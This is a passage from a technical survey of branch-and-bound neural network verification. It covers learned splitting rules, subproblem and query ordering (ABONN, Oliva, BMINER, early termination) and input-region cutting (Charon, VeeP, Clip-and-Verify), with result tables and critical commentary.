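- **State.** The current subproblem, described by each neuron's limits, whether its state is fixed, and the scores that rules such as polarity and BaBSR give it. The state also includes the number of unfixed neurons, the depth of the search and the number of splits so far.
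- **Action.** An unfixed neuron together with the half to examine first, on or off. The model thus decides both the partition and part of the order.
- **Reward.** A penalty, which the model receives once the verifier has finished with everything below the split.

If k neurons are unfixed before the split, the search below it could involve up to 2^k − 1 splits. The reward is

−(splits actually made) / (2^k − 1).

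With ten unfixed neurons, for example, the maximum is 1,023 splits. A choice that leads to 31 splits receives a penalty of 0.03, and one that leads to all 1,023 receives a penalty of 1. Swisa and Katz first tried a penalty of 1 for every split, but this did not guide the search well enough.

Dividing by the maximum makes penalties comparable at different depths but also makes them tiny when many neurons are unfixed. With 50 unfixed neurons, even a million splits would give a penalty of about one billionth. A choice that led to ten times as much work would have almost the same penalty in absolute terms. The model may therefore learn much more from the penalty about splits deep in the search than about those near the top.

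The model estimates the total future penalty of each action, weighting each step 0.9 times as much as the one before. Learning this purely by trial and error took too much computation and gave no overall gain. Swisa and Katz therefore first trained the model on Marabou runs that used hand-written rules. During this stage, the loss favors accurate estimates and a higher score for the rule's choice than for the alternatives.

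After 5,000 splits of this kind, the model trained on another 40,000 that it chose itself. It chose at random at first, then relied more and more on its own estimates until only 5% of its choices were random. Training also gradually put less weight on imitation, so that the model could depart from the rules it had learned from. Training each model on all 45,000 splits took two hours.

### Results on aircraft collision avoidance

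Swisa and Katz tested one model on safety properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and the other on the local robustness of a single ACAS Xu network. The table shows the number of queries solved with a one-hour timeout.

| Queries | Rule | Falsified | Certified | Total solved | Mean solver iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Learned | 42 | 105 | 147 | 839,000 |
| Safety | BaBSR | 41 | 104 | 145 | 779,000 |
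| Safety | Polarity | 40 | 103 | 143 | 795,000 |
| Safety | Pseudo-Impact | 23 | 84 | 107 | 1,184,000 |
| Robustness | Learned | 253 | 2,595 | 2,848 | 236,000 |
| Robustness | Polarity | 252 | 2,574 | 2,826 | 223,000 |
| Robustness | BaBSR | 244 | 2,550 | 2,794 | 266,000 |
| Robustness | Pseudo-Impact | 88 | 2,319 | 2,407 | 733,000 |

The learned rule solved the most queries in both tests, but its lead was small. Compared with Polarity, the fastest baseline, it reduced the average time by 10% on the safety queries and 6% on the robustness queries. It solved two more safety queries than BaBSR, a difference that could easily be due to chance because Swisa and Katz report only one trained model per test.

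The abstract also mentions a substantial reduction in solver iterations. That holds against Pseudo-Impact, but Polarity needed fewer iterations than the learned rule in both tests, and so did BaBSR on the safety queries. The counts are therefore little evidence that the learned rule finds much shorter searches than the best formulas.

All the methods used Pseudo-Impact for the first three levels of splits. This makes the comparison fair for the rest of the search, but it doesn't test the other rules on the splits that usually matter most. Lu and Kumar found that poor choices early or midway through a search can make it much longer, and Davis and colleagues concentrated their lookahead on the top few levels. The learned rule might have saved more if it had also been used for those first splits, or it might have chosen them badly. Likewise, the "Polarity" and "BaBSR" rows do not show how those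 rules perform over a whole search.

For the robustness experiment, Swisa and Katz report training on about 5% of the 3,000 queries, which would leave about 2,850 for testing, but the results cover 2,970. Either the model trained on fewer queries than stated or some training queries also appear in the results. An overlap could account for part of the 22-query lead over Polarity. The queries are also closely related, because each input appears with three different radii.

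### How far a trained rule transfers

Davis and colleagues object that trained rules depend on their training data. The clearest evidence comes from Lu and Kumar, who ran the model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs on 20 queries about an MNIST network. BaBSR was faster than the model on all 20.

Training a new model on MNIST solved that problem, though the time savings were smaller than on CIFAR-10. The new model took 29% less time than BaBSR on a small MNIST network, 19% less on a wide one and 37% less on a deep one. Fine-tuning during the run raised the saving on the wide network to 40%. On the small network, however, a commercial integer-programming solver was faster than the learned rule without fine-tuning, averaging 411 seconds compared with 623.

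Changing the verifier can also require new training. Lu and Kumar assume that the data, the features and the method of computing bounds stay the same when they apply their model to another network. When Jaeckle and colleagues switched to learned bounds, they trained a new splitting model to use with those bounds.

Within those limits, transfer worked well. The model trained on easy Base queries saved as much time on hard ones, and the same weights worked on the larger Wide and Deep networks. Jaeckle and colleagues also tested the combined method on Base with fixed radii instead of a radius chosen for each image. It beat the standard gradient method with BaBSR at all four radii, so the advantage did not depend entirely on how they had selected the queries. However, all three networks had similar layers and received the same robust training on the same data set.

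Swisa and Katz's safety results provide some evidence from another kind of network. The model trained on 5 per cent of the 180 safety queries, which is nine queries, so it can have seen only about nine of the 45 ACAS Xu networks in training. It still kept a small lead across the whole set. The 45 networks share one architecture and task, and Swisa and Katz leave transfer to other input sizes and architectures for future work.

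The objection therefore holds for changes of data set or bounding method, but it is too strong for larger or harder versions of the same problem. Training makes most sense for users who have thousands of queries about similar networks and expect to keep the same verifier. With fewer queries or a changing set of networks, FSB is the safer choice because it computes new estimates for every subproblem.

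## Which open subproblem or query to work on next

A splitting rule determines how to split a subproblem in two. When several subproblems are open, the verifier must also choose which one to split next. This choice mainly affects how soon the verifier finds a counterexample. Users with hundreds of queries must similarly choose which query to run first and when to give up on one.

### Three orders on one small tree

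The bounds in this tree are invented. The verifier bounds both halves as soon as it makes a split, and a positive bound proves a subproblem.

| Subproblem | Bound | Halves after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Root | −3.0 | A and B |
| A | −1.0 | A1 and A2 |
| B | −2.0 | B1 and B2 |
| A1 | −0.6 | A3 and A4 |
| A2 | +0.3 | – |
| B1 | −1.4 | B3 and B4 |
| B2 | +0.1 | – |
| A3 | −0.2 | A5 and A6 |
| A4 | +0.4 | – |

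First-in-first-out order splits the subproblems in the order in which they appeared, so it finishes one level of the tree before starting the next. Depth-first order stays in one branch (here A) until it has proved everything in it. Worst-bound-first order always splits the open subproblem with the lowest bound. The number of bounds each order computes depends on where the counterexample is:

| Order | Counterexample in B3 | Counterexample in A5 | No counterexample |
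|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Depth first | 13 | 9 | 13 |
| Worst bound first | 7 | 13 | 13 |

Worst-bound-first order works best if branch B's low bounds come from a real counterexample. If they come from a loose relaxation and the counterexample is in branch A, the search has to go through the whole tree.

### Monte Carlo tree search in ABONN

Fukuda and colleagues built their verifier, ABONN, around a score for how likely a subproblem is to contain a counterexample. The score is minus infinity for a proved subproblem and plus infinity if the verifier has found a real counterexample there. For a false alarm with bound p, it is

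λ·depth/K + (1 − λ)·p/p_min,

where depth is the number of splits made so far, K is the number of neurons in the network, p_min is the lowest bound, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The default is λ = 0.5. Depth counts because a bound that is still negative after many splits is less likely to be a false alarm.

Always following the highest score could trap the search in a misleading branch. ABONN therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, which also gives some time to branches it has seldom visited. Each round has four steps:

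1. Start at the root and move down. At each fork, choose the half with the highest value of R + c·√(2 ln N / n). R is the half's current reward, n is the number of subproblems in its part of the tree, and N is the same count for its parent. The default for c is 0.2.
2. On reaching a subproblem without halves, split it and bound both halves.
3. Give each half its score as a reward.
4. Go back up to the root, setting the reward of each subproblem on the way to the higher of its two halves' rewards.

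The square root is larger for a half with few subproblems below it, so the score of a neglected branch slowly rises. With c = 0, the search chooses by reward alone.

In Fukuda and colleagues' small example, the root has a bound of −2.7 and its halves have bounds of −2.52 and −2.65. If the network has four neurons and p_min is −2.7, the first half's reward is 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 2.52/2.7 = 0.592, and the second's is 0.616. Both get the same visit term, 0.2 × √(2 ln 3 / 1) = 0.296, so ABONN splits the second half. It finds a real counterexample there after computing two fewer bounds than first-in-first-out order would need.

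Suppose instead that this split had produced one proved subproblem and one false alarm with a bound of −0.75. The false alarm would score 0.5 × 2/4 + 0.5 × 0.75/2.7 = 0.389, and step 4 would lower the second half's reward from 0.616 to 0.389. The tree would now hold five subproblems, three of them in the second half. The totals at the root would be 0.592 + 0.359 = 0.951 for the first half and 0.389 + 0.207 = 0.596 for the second, so the next round would go to the first half.

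### Greedy search and simulated annealing in Oliva

Zhang and colleagues use the same score in their verifier, Oliva, but replace the tree search. The greedy version takes the half with the higher reward at every fork. Each reward is the highest score below that point, so the search always reaches the open subproblem with the highest score in the tree. With λ = 0, the search order is exactly worst-bound-first.

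The other version borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes many random moves at first and fewer as a "temperature" T falls. At each fork, it computes

q = exp(−(difference between the two rewards)/T).

With probability q, the search picks a half at random, and otherwise it takes the half with the higher reward. T starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% per round. If the rewards differ by 0.1, the search takes the less promising half about 45% of the time at the start and 6 or 7% of the time after 300 rounds. It never enters a proved half while the other is still open, because the difference in reward is then infinite.

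A second run can take a different path, which may help when the first one fails. Zhang and colleagues compared this version of Oliva with ABONN on 34 queries that have counterexamples. On several of the hard queries, repeated runs of Oliva found a counterexample and ABONN did not. Repeated runs also take more computing time, which gives Oliva an advantage in this comparison.

### Results for falsified and certified queries

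Both teams tested two MNIST networks and the Base, Wide and Deep CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Their baseline used first-in-first-out order with the same bounds and the same rule for choosing neurons, so only the order differed. The experiments used different sets of queries.

| Network | ABONN test: queries | Baseline solved | ABONN solved | Oliva test: queries | Baseline solved | Greedy Oliva solved | Annealing Oliva solved |
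|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 112 | 95 | 92 | 100 | 96 | 95 | 99 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 104 | 59 | 57 | 78 | 65 | 67 | 53 |
| Base | 115 | 27 | 106 | 173 | 42 | 154 | 159 |
| Wide | 101 | 26 | 75 | 196 | 40 | 131 | 112 |
| Deep | 120 | 23 | 67 | 143 | 33 | 92 | 87 |

With a better order, verifiers solved two to four times as many queries on the CIFAR-10 networks. Order made little difference on the MNIST networks, where ABONN solved slightly fewer queries than the baseline. Greedy Oliva's median speedup was 6.9 on Base, 3.0 on Wide and 2.8 on Deep, but only 1.0 and 1.1 on the MNIST networks. Fukuda and colleagues' abstract reports a maximum speedup of 24.7 for ABONN on CIFAR-10, while the body of the paper describes speedups of around 20 to 80.

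Most of the speedup came on queries with counterexamples. Among queries that both the baseline and Oliva falsified, the greedy version had a median speedup of about 2.5 on Base and about 3 on Deep. These figures leave out the queries the baseline never finished, which probably explains why the overall median on Base is so much higher. On certified queries, Oliva took about as long as the baseline.

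ABONN showed the same pattern on the smaller MNIST network. On Deep, however, it was also faster on certified queries, which changing the order alone should not do. Fukuda and colleagues suspect that the new order led the neuron rule to better splits, but they left this for future work.

Both teams also report large leads over α,β-CROWN. Greedy Oliva solved 539 of 690 queries, compared with 307 for α,β-CROWN and 343 for NeuralSAT. But the tests ran on an eight-core machine with no graphics processor listed, which probably put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage. The baseline that uses the same bounds is a fairer comparison.

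The choice of queries may also make both methods look better than they are. Zhang and colleagues kept a query if their baseline had to split it at least once, without checking whether a gradient attack could falsify it in seconds. NeuralSAT started with a random attack, and greedy Oliva still solved 226 queries that NeuralSAT did not, so some of the counterexamples were probably hard to find. A strong gradient attack would have been a tougher test of that.

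### Does a low bound point to a counterexample?

ABONN and Oliva both assume that a subproblem with a more negative bound is more likely to contain a counterexample. The bound equals the true lowest margin minus the relaxation error, so a bound of −2 could come from a true margin of −0.5 and an error of 1.5, or from a true margin of +1 and an error of 3. Only the first subproblem contains a counterexample, but both get the same score if they are at the same depth. Fukuda and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards "may not always be accurate" and give this as their reason for exploring other branches.

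The depth term is meant to correct for this error, but at the default setting on a large network, it matters only when two bounds are almost equal. The Wide network has 6,244 neurons, so twenty splits add only 0.0016 to the score, while the bound term can be as large as 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues' test of λ gives some indirect evidence about the assumption. They ran greedy Oliva on 25 Wide queries with values of λ from 0 to 1, and the average speedup over the baseline stayed between 3.39 and 4.69. At λ = 1, the verifier does not use the size of the bound. It continues from the deepest open subproblem, breaking ties at random, yet it was more than three times as fast as the baseline. This suggests that most of the gain comes from going deep early, where the relaxation is tight enough to reveal a real counterexample, and that the bound adds a smaller improvement.

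The annealing results support the same conclusion. Most of the search trees had between 50 and 1,000 subproblems, so T was still fairly high for much of a typical search and many choices were random. Even so, the annealing version solved 510 queries, while the greedy one solved 539. A depth-first baseline would show how much the bound contributes, but neither team included one.

A better score might use the gap between the real and relaxed margins at the input where the relaxed margin is lowest. This gap indicates how loose the relaxation is there, and the verifier already has it because it runs the real network on that input to check for a false alarm. Both existing scores use the result of that run only to decide whether the counterexample is real.

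### Skipping subproblems

The bound is a more reliable guide to progress towards a proof. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded how the bound changed along each path from the root in α,β-CROWN's search trees. On four of five networks, the bound never fell on 97% to 99% of paths. On the four-layer MNIST network, this was true of only 72% of paths, although 97% of individual steps did not lower the bound. The bound can fall because α,β-CROWN tunes the slopes of its relaxation separately for each subproblem.

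If the bound rises steadily, the verifier doesn't need to compute it after every split. Ren and colleagues' verifier, BMINER, makes several splits at once and looks for the point on each path where the bound turns positive. One version takes larger and larger jumps until it passes this point, then finds it by repeated halving. The other extrapolates. If the bound has risen from −3.0 to −2.4 over two splits, for example, it should reach zero after about eight more.

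Skipping bounds that would fail can shorten a proof, which changing the order cannot do, because the verifier has to prove only the subproblems at the ends of the paths. In the invented tree, seven of the 13 bounds were for these end subproblems, and the other six failed. A tree of splits always has one more end subproblem than inner subproblems, so if all bounds take equally long, perfect skipping would save just under half the time on a proof. On 500 queries, BMINER cut the average time by 17% to 30%, with a maximum of 44.7%.

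### Reusing earlier runs

ABONN and Oliva adapt their order during a search, but they start each query from scratch with the same formula. No published verifier appears to train a model on past queries to choose among open subproblems. Swisa and Katz's model comes closest. It learns which half of a new split to examine first but does not compare subproblems across the tree.

A verifier can also reuse an earlier search without training a model. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a network that has changed slightly, for instance because some weights were removed or stored with less precision. Its verifier, Olive, takes the original network's search tree and first revisits the branches whose depth and old bounds suggest a counterexample. An earlier tool, IVAN, reuses the tree without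 ordering it. In tests on 1,445 queries about 15 altered networks, Olive was clearly faster than IVAN on queries with counterexamples and about equally fast on certified ones.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) passes combinations of neuron states that one query has ruled out to later queries. To find the largest radius at which a network is robust around an input, a verifier has to check that input at many radii. A combination that is impossible within a large radius is also impossible within a smaller one, so the verifier can skip it there. This removes subproblems but does not decide the order of the rest.

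### Stopping queries that will time out

For whole queries, researchers have trained models on past runs. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, predict whether a query will time out and stop it early if so. Their method uses two kinds of information:

- **Fixed features**, which describe the query before any splitting. They include the gap between the two highest class scores, the first bounds, the lowest margin that a failed attack reached, and the number of unstable neurons.
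- **Changing features**, which describe the search so far. They include the number of subproblems, the share already proved, the current overall bounds, the depth of the tree, and the time taken by the last batch.

The time limit is 600 seconds, and every 10 seconds the method predicts whether the verifier will time out. Each of these checkpoints has its own random forest, which combines the votes of 200 decision trees. If the forest's confidence in a timeout exceeds a threshold, the verifier stops and returns "unknown", so a wrong prediction can lose an answer that the verifier would have found.

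Kaulen and colleagues tested the method on α,β-CROWN and two other branch-and-bound verifiers, VeriNet and Oval. For each verifier, the table gives their total results across all the benchmarks.

| Verifier | Time without stopping | Solved without stopping | Threshold 0.99: time, queries lost | Threshold 0.9: time, queries lost | Threshold 0.5: time, queries lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 326 h | 5,785 | 71 h, 17 | 49 h, 41 | 35 h, 160 |
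| VeriNet | 434 h | 4,558 | 132 h, 18 | 55 h, 58 | 21 h, 256 |
| Oval | 313 h | 3,005 | 39 h, 6 | 21 h, 21 | 10 h, 90 |

At the strictest threshold, the method saved 77% of the total time and lost 0.3% of the solved queries. Kaulen and colleagues report a lower average saving of 64% because they weight each combination of verifier and benchmark equally, including some with few timeouts to avoid.

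The overall loss is only 0.3% partly because many queries are solved within the first 10 seconds, before the first prediction. Among solvable queries that ran longer, the method stopped an average of 5% before they were solved. The worst case was VeriNet on the Marabou benchmark, where the method stopped 53%. Few Marabou queries finish between 10 and 600 seconds, so the forests had few examples to learn from.

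The savings also exclude the time spent collecting training data. Kaulen and colleagues ran every query until it finished or timed out, trained the forests on four fifths of the queries from one benchmark, and simulated early stopping on the rest. Fitting a forest takes only about 0.16 seconds, but for α,β-CROWN on the 500 Marabou queries, the full runs of 400 training queries would take about 41 hours, and stopping early on the other 100 would save about 10 hours. The method therefore suits users who already have records of past runs.

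Predicting the exact running time proved harder. Kaulen and colleagues made one prediction per query, 10 seconds into the run, and concluded that the results did not generalise well enough to be useful. But a user needs only the ranking of the times to order queries by them. For α,β-CROWN, the rank correlation between predicted and actual times, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was between 0.59 and 0.95 on ten of the eleven benchmarks. It was −0.37 on the last, where α,β-CROWN solved only one query after the first 10 seconds. A user could use these predictions as the times in the p/c rule, but would first have to run each query for 10 seconds.

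### Which query to start first

The order of whole queries matters when a few answers can settle a larger question, such as which of several networks is the most robust. König, Hoos and van Rijn (2024), in *Accelerating Adversarially Robust Model Selection for Deep Neural Networks via Racing*, combined a query order with a race between networks. In each round, the method verifies one image per network, then drops every network with fewer proofs than the leader.

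If the images were taken in random order, one unlucky image could eliminate the best network. Each network therefore starts with the images on which its two highest class scores are closest, because a small change to these images is most likely to change the predicted class. König (2025) reports in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* that images with adversarial examples tended to have smaller gaps between the two scores. Some had large gaps, but only for networks that were not robust on any image, which are eliminated early anyway.

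The tests covered 31 MNIST networks and 27 CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 images each. Full verification took 1,380 processor hours for MNIST and 558 GPU hours for CIFAR-10. The sorted race found the most robust network in both sets and was 108 times faster for MNIST and 42 times faster for CIFAR-10, taking about 13 hours for each. Much of this speedup comes from dropping networks, since a race in random order also avoids most of the queries. Sorting makes it safer to drop networks early, and König found that the sorted race settled on the best network after fewer images than the unsorted one. The race identifies the most robust network, but measuring how robust it is would still require running that network's remaining queries.

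## Learning where to cut the input region

A verifier that cuts the input region must choose a coordinate and a position for each cut. Pieces that are too large can't be certified because their bounds are too loose, and cutting the region too finely makes the proof unnecessarily long. Charon, a verifier from 2019, chooses its cuts with a policy trained on earlier queries. VeeP, from 2022, predicts the size of each piece from the pieces it has already tried in the same query.

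### Few inputs or many pixels

Halving the range of every input once produces 2^d boxes for d inputs, which is 32 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and about 10^236 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. A verifier does not have to cut every input, but cutting only a few pixels barely helps. If every input contributes equally to the width of a bound, halving the range of one input narrows the bound by 10% with five inputs and by 0.06% with 784. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) adds that the inputs of an image are often so interconnected that a verifier has to cut several before its precision improves. Splitting on a neuron avoids this problem because one neuron usually depends on many inputs.

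Bunel and colleagues tested a rule called BaBSB, which simulates cutting each coordinate in half, estimates the lower bound in both halves with a fast formula, and picks the coordinate whose worse half has the highest bound. BaBSB solved 98.4% of 188 queries about ACAS networks within one hour, while Reluplex, an early verifier that splits neurons, solved 79.26% in two hours. On 20 sampled queries, BaBSB needed about a tenth as many subproblems as a rule that always halves the longest side, and it took no longer per subproblem. On an MNIST network, each BaBSB decision requires 1,568 estimates, compared with ten for the ACAS networks, and the rule did much worse than an integer-programming solver even on easy queries.

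Cutting the input region does not always work well, even when a network has few inputs. On Bunel and colleagues' small networks with highly correlated neurons and only 5 to 25 inputs, the two rules that cut the input region did worst of all the methods. Splitting a neuron achieves more than usual in these networks because it nearly fixes other neurons too.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that input splitting has the advantage of working with any activation function. Splitting neurons can give a complete verifier only if the activation function is piecewise linear, as ReLU is.

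### Better cuts without learning

Input splitting suits control systems because a few numbers, such as position and speed, describe the state of a vehicle. CLIPPER, the verifier introduced in *Closing the Loop*, follows a neural network controller and the system it steers over many time steps. It can cut the set of starting states, which is an ordinary input split, or the set of states at a later step. It chooses a cut with a formula that uses the gradient of the bound to estimate how much each possible cut would help, and then cuts at or near the middle of the range.

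In two tests, CLIPPER made 96 pieces both when it cut only the starting states and when it could also cut later states. Allowing later cuts gave tighter bounds, with the computed set of final states 27% and 40% smaller in volume, but took 25% and 15% longer. Since the number of pieces was the same, the tighter bounds came from where the cuts were made.

A verifier can also shrink a box without splitting it. If the linear lower bound on the margin is positive in only part of the box, an ordinary verifier treats the whole box as unproved and splits it. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a smaller box around the unproved part and discards the rest. Suppose two inputs each range from 0 to 1 and the bound is x1 + x2 − 0.5. The margin can be negative only where x1 + x2 is below 0.5. That region fits inside a box with sides of 0.5, so the verifier can discard three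 quarters of the original box.

Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. Their slower alternative, complete clipping, uses the triangle itself to tighten the bounds of individual neurons. The table gives results for α,β-CROWN on three benchmarks with few inputs. LSNC contains queries about the stability of control systems. In the relaxed version, the verifier splits each box and then clips the two halves separately.

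| Benchmark | Subproblems, no clipping | Subproblems, relaxed | Subproblems, complete | Time, no clipping | Time, relaxed | Time, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 150 s | 169 s |
| LSNC | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 98 s | 84 s |
| NN4Sys | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

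Complete clipping cut the number of subproblems on LSNC by 96% but the running time by only 27%, and on NN4Sys it made the verifier slower. Clipping matters most on very hard queries. For one stability query about a flying robot with rotors, α,β-CROWN without clipping ran out of time after three days. It finished in about 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. On a larger version of the task, it finished only with complete clipping.

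α,β-CROWN included clipping when it won the 2025 competition, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Charon and VeeP are older, so their published tests compare them with verifiers that cut boxes but do not clip them.

### Charon's trained policy

Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues introduced Charon in *Optimization and Abstraction*. Charon combines a gradient attack with a proof method and repeats both on smaller and smaller boxes:

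1. Run a gradient attack on the box. Call the input with the lowest margin it finds x*. If the margin there is zero or negative, stop and report x* as a counterexample.
2. Let the policy choose an abstract domain, which is the kind of shape that will enclose the possible values in each layer.
3. Try to certify the box with these shapes. If this succeeds, the box is finished.
4. Otherwise let the policy choose a coordinate and a position, cut the box there, and repeat the procedure on both parts.

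The policy chooses between two kinds of shape: intervals, which bound each value separately, and zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with flat sides that can also capture how values vary together. This makes zonotopes more precise but slower. The policy also sets how many shapes the verifier may use at once, since several small shapes can fit more tightly than a single large one.

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a small network and a square region in which both inputs range from 0.3 to 0.7. Zonotopes fail to certify the whole square, so the policy cuts it where the first input is 0.5. Zonotopes then certify the left half but not the right. The policy cuts the right half where the second input is 0.42, and intervals are enough to certify the smaller of the two new pieces. The final proof uses zonotopes and intervals to cover three pieces of different sizes.

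To make these choices, the policy uses four measurements:

- the distance from the centre of the box to x*;
- the margin at x*;
- the size of the network's gradient at x*;
- the average side length of the box.

It multiplies the measurements by a table of learned weights to produce five numbers. Two set the kind of shape and how many to use. Another two choose whether to cut the box along its longest side or along the input with the most influence on the correct class's score. The fifth sets the position of the cut, from 0 at the middle of the box to 1 at x*. If the chosen input ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 0.9 at x*, a value of 0 puts the cut at 0.5, and a value of 0.5 puts it at 0.7. Cutting just short of x* leaves x* in a small piece, where the bounds are tight, but the other piece is almost as large as the original box.

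To guarantee that the procedure ends, Charon also accepts x* as a counterexample if its margin is positive but below a tiny tolerance. A reported counterexample may therefore be barely classified correctly, but this does not affect certificates.

### Training by Bayesian optimisation

Anderson and colleagues trained this policy with Bayesian optimisation, which needs only a score for each set of weights it tries. Gradient training does not suit the policy, because a tiny change in the weights can switch the verifier to a different kind of shape and abruptly change the running time. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far, which estimates the scores of untried weights and the uncertainty of each estimate. It then tries the weights with the largest expected improvement over the best score, and updates the model. This is a form of active learning, but it takes place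 before the verifier is used.

The score comes from running Charon on a set of training queries. A solved query counts as the time it took, and a query unsolved after 700 seconds counts as 1,400 seconds. Suppose there are 12 queries. A policy that solves all of them in 300 seconds each totals 3,600 seconds. A policy that solves 11 in 100 seconds each but fails on the last totals 2,500 seconds, so it would score better. A larger penalty for failures would favour slower but more precise policies.

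The training set had 12 queries, all about an ACAS Xu network. Anderson and colleagues suggest that so few were enough because the policy has few inputs, which makes it less likely to overfit. The small number of inputs also suits Bayesian optimisation, which works with at most a few tens of weights.

### What learning added to Charon

Anderson and colleagues tested Charon on 602 queries about seven MNIST and CIFAR networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds of processor time. In each query, every pixel above a certain brightness can become brighter, up to the maximum, while the other pixels stay fixed. This leaves fewer dimensions to cut than if every pixel could change.

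One baseline, AI2, uses the same kinds of shape but requires the user to choose one in advance and cannot find counterexamples. Charon solved 84.7% more queries than AI2 with single zonotopes and was 1.12 times as fast on the queries both solved. Against AI2 with up to 64 zonotopes at once, it solved 59.7% more queries and was 6.15 times as fast on those both solved. On the 585 queries about networks without convolutional layers, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal, which cuts the input region by a fixed rule, and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex.

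Some of this lead comes from the gradient attack. Charon falsified 123 of the 585 queries, while Reluplex falsified one and ReluVal none. Any verifier can run such an attack, with or without a learned policy.

To measure the effect of learning, Anderson and colleagues compared Charon with ReluVal on robust queries only. ReluVal solved 35% to 70% of the queries that Charon solved, depending on the network. But ReluVal encloses values in a different kind of shape, which Charon's software did not support, so the comparison does not isolate the learned policy's contribution. A better test would be to replace Charon's learned policy with a fixed rule, such as always using zonotopes and halving the input region along its longest side.

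The same gap makes it hard to judge how well the policy transfers. It was trained on an aircraft network with five inputs and used on image networks with hundreds or thousands of inputs, a much bigger change than the one on which Lu and Kumar's model failed. Such a transfer is possible because none of the policy's four measurements depends on the number of inputs or neurons. But the good results may depend little on the particular weights learned in training.

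### VeeP and changes in brightness or colour

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, study whole-image changes, such as changes in brightness, contrast or hue. A single number δ, which they call the diameter, gives the size of the change. Every pixel may change, but the region has only one dimension, so cutting it is practical even for large photographs. Their verifier, VeeP, gives the network a new first layer that turns δ into the altered image. Without this layer, the verifier would have to let all pixels vary independently, which would cause many more false alarms.

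VeeP starts from the original image and certifies the range of δ one piece at a time. It sends each piece to GPUPoly, an existing incomplete verifier, and moves on to the next if GPUPoly certifies it. VeeP aims to certify as much of a given range as possible in the least time.

The usual alternative is branch and bound, which tries the whole range first and halves every piece that fails. Suppose GPUPoly can certify pieces that are at most slightly shorter than 1/32 of the range. Halving then has to continue down to 1/64, which takes 64 successful calls and 63 failed ones. With pieces of the ideal length, 33 calls would be enough. Another alternative is uniform splitting, which uses pieces of equal length. They have to be short enough for the hardest part of the range, so they are shorter than necessary everywhere else.

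### Proof velocity and sensitivity

To choose the length of the next piece, VeeP predicts how quickly GPUPoly will certify it and whether it will succeed at all.

Proof velocity is the certified diameter divided by the time it took, or zero if the attempt failed. A longer piece makes more progress, but on large networks it also takes longer because GPUPoly performs more refinement steps. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen observed that the time grows roughly exponentially with the length, which gives

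V(δ) = a·δ·exp(−bδ),

where δ is now the length of the piece. If b is zero, all pieces take the same time and longer ones are always better. Otherwise the velocity rises to a peak at δ = 1/b and then falls.

Sensitivity measures how clearly a piece passes the test. It is the lower bound on the correct class's score minus the highest upper bound on any other class's score. GPUPoly certifies the piece if this is positive. The sensitivity also shows how close an attempt came to succeeding or failing. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen model it as

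S(δ) = p + q·exp(rδ).

When the sensitivity falls as pieces get longer, q is negative and r is positive. At δ = 0, the piece is a single image and S equals that image's actual margin.

The exponential shape comes from unstable neurons. A single image has none, but their number grows as the piece gets longer, and each one makes the bounds loosen faster. In a small example network, the sensitivity stays at 2.8 until δ reaches 1. One neuron then becomes unstable, and the sensitivity falls by 1 per unit of length. At δ = 2, a second neuron becomes unstable, and the sensitivity falls by 2.2 per unit. In a large network, the straight segments between these changes are so short that together they look like an exponential curve.

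VeeP chooses the length with the highest predicted velocity among those with positive predicted sensitivity. Suppose b = 50, p = 1.2, q = −0.2 and r = 120. The velocity peaks at 1/50 = 0.02. The sensitivity starts at 1 and reaches zero when exp(120δ) = 6, at δ = ln(6)/120, or about 0.0149. At 0.02 it would be about −1, so a piece of that length would fail. VeeP therefore chooses a length just below 0.0149, where the velocity is still 96% of its peak. If r were 60, the sensitivity would stay positive up to about 0.030, and VeeP would choose 0.02 because a longer piece could succeed but would take too much time.

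### Fitting the curves during the run

The parameters vary with the image, the network and the position in the range, so VeeP refits them before every piece. It uses the results of the previous two pieces, because neighbouring pieces tend to have similar curves. Trying several lengths first would take a full call to GPUPoly for each one.

Two results are enough to estimate a and b. Suppose a piece of length 0.010 took 5.0 seconds and one of length 0.014 took 6.1 seconds. The extra 0.004 increased the time by a factor of 1.22, so b is ln(1.22)/0.004, or about 50.

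The sensitivity curve has three parameters, so fitting it requires a third result. VeeP gets one by running the network on the image where the next piece starts, which gives the exact sensitivity at length zero and takes far less time than a call to GPUPoly. It also shifts the two earlier sensitivities by the difference between the old and new starting values. For example, if the margin was 1.5 at the start of the previous piece and is 1.3 at the start of the new one, VeeP subtracts 0.2 from the previous piece's sensitivity. It then fits both curves by least squares.

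VeeP gives the first two pieces fixed, very short lengths because it has no earlier results to use. In one example with an ImageNet photograph, it had to certify brightness changes up to 0.2. It started with pieces of 0.0001 and 0.001, then predicted a length of 0.0028 for the third.

### Recovering from a failed prediction

If GPUPoly cannot certify a piece, VeeP tries a shorter one from the same starting point. The failed attempt still gives a sensitivity, which becomes one of the results used for the next fit. VeeP also makes three corrections to every prediction before using it:

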